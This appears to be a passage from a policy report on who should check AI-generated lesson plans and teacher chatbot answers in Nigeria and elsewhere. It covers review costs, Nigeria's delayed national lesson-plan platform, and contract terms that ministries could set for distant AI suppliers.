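The remaining option is for the operator or an outside body to check answers after teachers receive them. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, offers teachers in north-eastern Nigeria a WhatsApp tool called aprendIA, and its specialists review the responses for quality, accuracy and safety. The organisation estimates the cost at about $13 per teacher per year at scale.

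That would be $260,000 a year for 20,000 teachers, or less than four cents per answer if each teacher sends ten requests a week. Ten minutes' reading by a specialist on a hypothetical wage of $5 an hour would cost 83 cents, so at this price specialists could read only a small share of the answers.

Checking live use comes too late for the first class that gets a wrong answer. It also relies on the operator to look hard for its own mistakes, and it may stop when the grant ends. A university or exam board would have less reason to overlook errors, but it can check only the records the operator shares. An independent evaluation of aprendIA is due to start in 2027, but it will measure classroom practice and learning rather than count wrong answers.

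| Who checks | Example | Main cost | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | theTeacher.AI, Sierra Leone | Teachers' time, perhaps 60 hours a year each | Teachers lack knowledge, books or time |
| A central body, for a fixed library | Technical e-books, Nigeria | Expert review before release | Reviewers are rushed or the library goes out of date |
| A central body, for the tool's sources | FHI 360's chatbot, Madagascar | Review of sources and dearer requests | The sources lack the answer or the model misuses them |
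| The operator or an outside body, during use | aprendIA, Nigeria | Part of about $13 per teacher per year | Reviewers see too few answers, or funding ends |

A ministry can and probably should combine these arrangements. A plan that will reach thousands of classes deserves a full review before release. For a lesson that one teacher requests for one class, approved sources and sampling are more realistic. Teachers can then concentrate on choosing examples and adjusting the level. Regardless of who checks the text, the duty to correct a mistake should fall on whoever can change it for everyone, because teachers can correct only their own copies.

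### Nigeria's centrally produced lesson plans

The Teachers Registration Council of Nigeria chose a central library for its national lesson plans. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is often not legally binding, with the company GMIND AI. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *TRCN to roll out AI-generated lesson plan nationwide* describes a planned platform covering all subjects, due to launch on 6 October. Teachers confident with technology would get plans with simulations, and other teachers would get prescriptive plans they could use unchanged. The council's registrar, Ronke Soyombo, wanted pupils to learn about the kingdoms of Ife and Benin as well as the Victorians.

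The launch seems to have been delayed. The Teachers Registration Council of Nigeria's *News and announcements* page lists a new portal for registering teachers in October 2025, but no lesson-plan platform up to June 2026. On 30 June 2026 Soyombo still described the digitisation of lesson plans as a future project that needed the education ministry's approval, according to the Federal Ministry of Information and National Orientation's *SERVICOM And TRCN Partner To Boost Education Delivery In Nigeria* (2026). At the same meeting the head of SERVICOM, the government's office for service standards, pointed out that the council had carried out little of its previous work plan.

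The council did hold a one-day workshop in Abuja to validate plans in 26 core subjects. Acheme and Muhammad report in *Nigeria Moves to Standardise Lesson Plans for Teachers* that the council selected outstanding teachers from all six geopolitical zones as reviewers. The plans included AI-generated ones that teachers without internet access could print. They were to reach all 774 local government areas before teachers began using them in September 2026. There seems to be no public report that this has happened.

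One day is very short for this job. If each of the 26 subjects had only one year-long course of 100 lessons, there would be 2,600 plans. At ten minutes each, they would take 433 hours to read, which is a full day's work for 54 people. The plans cover both basic and later schooling, so there are probably many more than 2,600. The teachers who validated them may have read samples or done some of the work beforehand, but neither would be obvious to a teacher who receives a plan marked as validated.

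It is also unclear who would correct a plan after schools had printed it. NERDC's new rules cover textbooks and "other instructional resources", which could include AI-written lesson plans. But the public accounts mention only the registration council's workshop and the education ministry's approval. If each body assumes the other has checked the facts, they may go unchecked.

Adam and Lester think national curation of this kind can reduce teachers' workload but may take away some of their autonomy. Nigeria's minister of state for education, Suwaiba Sa'id Ahmad, said teachers would remain free to adapt the plans. That freedom helps with value fit but does much less to make the plans correct.

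### UNESCO guidance and national policies

UNESCO spread responsibility more widely in its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023). It recommends that suppliers explain the limits of their tools and handle complaints promptly, though "promptly" could mean a day or a school term. It recommends that institutions audit what the tools produce and check that they suit pupils' ages. UNESCO also warns that generative AI can further marginalise minority views. This division of work is sensible, but governments and companies are free to ignore it.

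India's government took a similar approach to AI in general in its November 2025 governance guidelines. It made human oversight one of its principles and asked companies to give people a way to report harm and to resolve reports within a reasonable time. It chose not to propose a separate AI law for the time being, so much of this relies on companies' goodwill. A teacher in Karnataka who reports a wrong answer key and hears nothing may have little recourse.

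Nigeria launched its National Education Technology Strategy on 17 November 2026. In *FG launches national education technology strategy to transform Nigeria's education system*, Onah (2026) reports that the education minister, Tunji Alausa, described it as a common framework for coordinating investment in infrastructure, learning platforms and teacher preparation. Onah mentions no rule on accuracy or human review, though a short news story about a launch could easily omit one. Separately, the technical education board has set up a committee to write an AI strategy for its colleges, with quality assurance and governance among its five themes.

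None of the three specifies whom a school should call about a wrong answer key or how long the correction will take. A ministry can settle both in a contract.

### Contract terms for a distant developer

Taleemabad, the company behind Lesson Genie, was the only supplier of AI-written lesson plans to Islamabad's public schools. According to EdTech Hub, the programme reached 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 pupils. Relying on one supplier is risky, but it gives a ministry one company to hold responsible. Some contract terms would help when such a company is far away.

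| Subject | Example of a term |
|---|---|
| Records | The supplier stores every answer with its number, date and version. The ministry's reviewers draw their own random sample each month, with names removed. |
| Model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice, and shows how the old and new versions answer the ministry's test requests. |
| Corrections | The supplier blocks dangerous content within a day. It corrects wrong facts and answer keys within five school days and messages everyone who received them. |
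| Reports | Teachers can report a fault by text or voice note in any language the tool offers, and a person who speaks it replies within a week. |
| Exit | The ministry receives the lesson plans, textbook passages, test requests and expert marks in a usable format. The supplier keeps the tool running for six months, then switches it off. |

A supplier that draws its own sample can pick good examples, so it matters who draws it. Most education companies build on another company's model and can't promise more notice of a change than they get themselves. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A school year is much longer than that, so a ministry may have to accept a change in the middle of a term, though it can still insist on seeing the test results first.

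An exit term should also cover the phone number that teachers message. If the supplier keeps it, the next operator has to find every teacher again, and the old chatbot may go on answering.

Public buyers in Europe can already use similar terms. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists backed by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to record the system's activity automatically, accept audits, correct faults as soon as it knows of them, and hand over the buyer's data on request. The EU's AI Act lists marking exams and deciding admissions as high-risk, but not writing lesson plans, so European law would not require most of these safeguards for a lesson-planning tool. A ministry in any country could still copy the clauses, but it would have to set its own deadlines in days and add a reporting line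 in the languages its teachers speak.

A ministry can also make testing a condition of bidding. According to the Center for Global Development's *The London Convening*, the 30 experts behind the four-level playbook thought that agreed minimum evaluations could help governments set expectations when they buy AI products. A bidder might have to submit expert reviews of its tool's responses to 50 typical requests in each language, which could at least rule out a tool that writes poor Kinyarwanda.

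### Enforcing the terms with few staff

An official could reasonably object that nobody will enforce these rules and contracts. A ministry that can't keep unapproved textbooks out of schools is unlikely to read chat logs every month. The London experts acknowledged that many governments lack the resources for advanced evaluation, and suing a foreign company over a wrong answer key would hardly be worth the cost.

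The ministry has more power over the supplier before it pays. If it pays $260,000 a year for 20,000 teachers, it could hold back a fifth ($52,000) until independent markers have reported on the year's samples. If the ministry forgets, it keeps the money, so the supplier has a strong reason to remind it. Marking 300 answers a month in each of four languages takes about 2,400 hours a year, which costs $12,000 at $5 an hour. The ministry could pay for this from the contract budget and hire examiners or college lecturers who already know the syllabus. It would still need one official who understands the contract and stays in the job.

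Giving markers power over a payment also creates an opportunity for bribery. Akintoye Hassan, who chairs the Lagos branch of Nigeria's teachers' union, has similarly asked whether members of the new textbook committees would extort money from publishers. Having two people mark the same answers separately, and publishing the results with names removed, would make bribery harder.

Strict terms can also keep small companies out. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha recommend reforming procurement so that start-ups can compete. A start-up may not survive a year without a fifth of its income. For a pilot as small as Lesson Genie's, access to records and a clean exit may be enough. The ministry could add deadlines and held-back payments if it extends the tool to thousands of schools.

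No contract covers a teacher who opens a free chatbot on a personal phone. The ministry pays nothing for the chatbot, so it has no payment to withhold, and the AI company may never learn that a teacher used its answer in a lesson. The ministry could still accept reports of mistakes from any tool on its reporting line. If several teachers reported the same wrong fact, it could warn all the others, including those who had never used the official tool.
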